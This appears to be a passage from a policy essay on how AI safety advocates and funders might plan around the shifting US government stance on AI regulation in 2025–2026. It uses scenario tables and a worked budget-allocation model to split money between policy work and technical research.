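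Writers in 2025 were mostly more careful. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) described a retreat that had spread beyond Washington, whatever Trump's part in it. In Context's *How are Trump's policies affecting global AI safety laws?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the administration to favour minimal regulation at home and abroad. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* described the obstacles to holding technology companies accountable as "greater than ever".

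These statements were accurate when people made them, and none of those people said that the opportunity had gone for good. Ó hÉigeartaigh's expectation held for more than a year, until the order of June 2026. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) described the order as a sharp change. The mistake in 2025 would have been to treat a description of the current administration's attitude as a forecast for the next decade. Some people probably did, but there are fewer published examples than the accusation suggests.

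### Choices that pay under all three claims

Someone who puts 44 percent on the spike and 44 percent on waves has to hire staff or draft a bill before knowing which is true. It helps to separate work that is useful in any case from work that is useful only if one claim is true.

| Choice | If a spike | If a step | If waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft bills | States may still use the text | Legislators can use it in any session | A proposal is ready at the next shock |
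| Train people to test models | They can work for developers or researchers | They staff permanent agencies | Governments have experts at once |
| Collect evidence on incidents | Developers can learn from it | Regulators can improve existing rules | It shows what the next law must cover |
| Build ties to both parties | They help protect what already exists | They help rules survive elections | Either party may be in power at the next shock |
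| Spend everything on the first opening | **Best choice** | Unnecessary haste | May strengthen opponents for the next round |
| Campaign every year for stricter law | Mostly wasted | **Best choice** | Weak in quiet years |
| Save money for the next shock | No shock comes | Delays useful work | **Best choice** |

A drafted bill is worth far less if the surge was a spike, but a few months of legal work costs little compared with a national campaign. Drafts also go out of date, especially if their rules depend on a fixed amount of computing power, so somebody has to keep revising them.

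The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill shows what early drafting can achieve. The senators introduced it in September 2025, when federal interest in safety rules was low. When Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews in June 2026, Hawley could point that same day to a finished bill that would make reporting and monitoring mandatory, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Congress has not passed the bill, so it has so far gained its sponsors only a place in the debate.

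Voluntary federal work can also prepare for later legislation. Just Security points out that Trump's June order called for a government benchmark to determine when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous. A future licensing law would need such a test, and testers can use it even if no such law passes.

Collecting evidence on incidents should start first, because nobody can go back and record what companies failed to report. After the break-ins of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI found that voluntary reports were not enough and called for three things to be in place before the next major incident: mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and a government able to respond.

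Awareness campaigns are a weaker investment if waves are likely. If smaller harms come first, as Leicht expects, advocates would be paying for attention that incidents would later bring anyway. They would still need someone to explain what an incident meant, but that is a smaller job than persuading the public to care.

### How far to move the money

A funder could turn these beliefs into a budget split between policy work and technical research. Suppose returns diminish so that each doubling of spending in a field adds the same benefit. The best split is then in proportion to the fields' values:

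policy share = value of policy work / (value of policy work + value of technical research)

Let technical research be worth 3 under every claim, and policy work 1 under a spike, 5 under a step and 4 under waves. At the end of 2023 policy work has an expected value of

(0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.3 × 4) = 3.1

and its share is 3.1/6.1, or 51 percent.

| Belief | Expected value of policy work | Policy share of the budget |
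|---|---|---|
| Worked example, end of 2023 | 3.10 | 51% |
| After the 2025 reversal | 2.78 | 48% |
| After the 2026 return | 3.88 | 56% |
| Certain of a step | 5.00 | 63% |
| Certain of a spike | 1.00 | 25% |

A funder with $10 million a year should therefore have moved about $300,000 out of policy in 2025 and about $800,000 back in 2026. A funder who was sure in 2023 that the surge would last, and sure in 2025 that it was an anomaly, would have cut policy spending from $6.3 million to $2.5 million just before the White House started looking for people who could test models.

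The shares are not very sensitive to the exact values. If policy work is worth nothing after a spike, they become 47, 44 and 56 percent. If the reversal was mostly an accident of the election, they are 51, 50 and 58 percent, so two funders who disagreed about the election should still have had similar budgets. The result would change more if technical research depended on policy, for instance because companies adopt expensive safety methods only when the law requires it. Research would then be worth less after a spike, and there would be even less reason to move money into it in 2025.

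Real budgets should change even more slowly, because an organisation that dismisses experienced staff can't rehire them in the week of an incident. But a funder could redirect its policy money without changing the total. Trump's return made new federal safety rules much less likely for a time, while California was still writing a bill on frontier AI, so a funder could move lobbyists from Washington to Sacramento.
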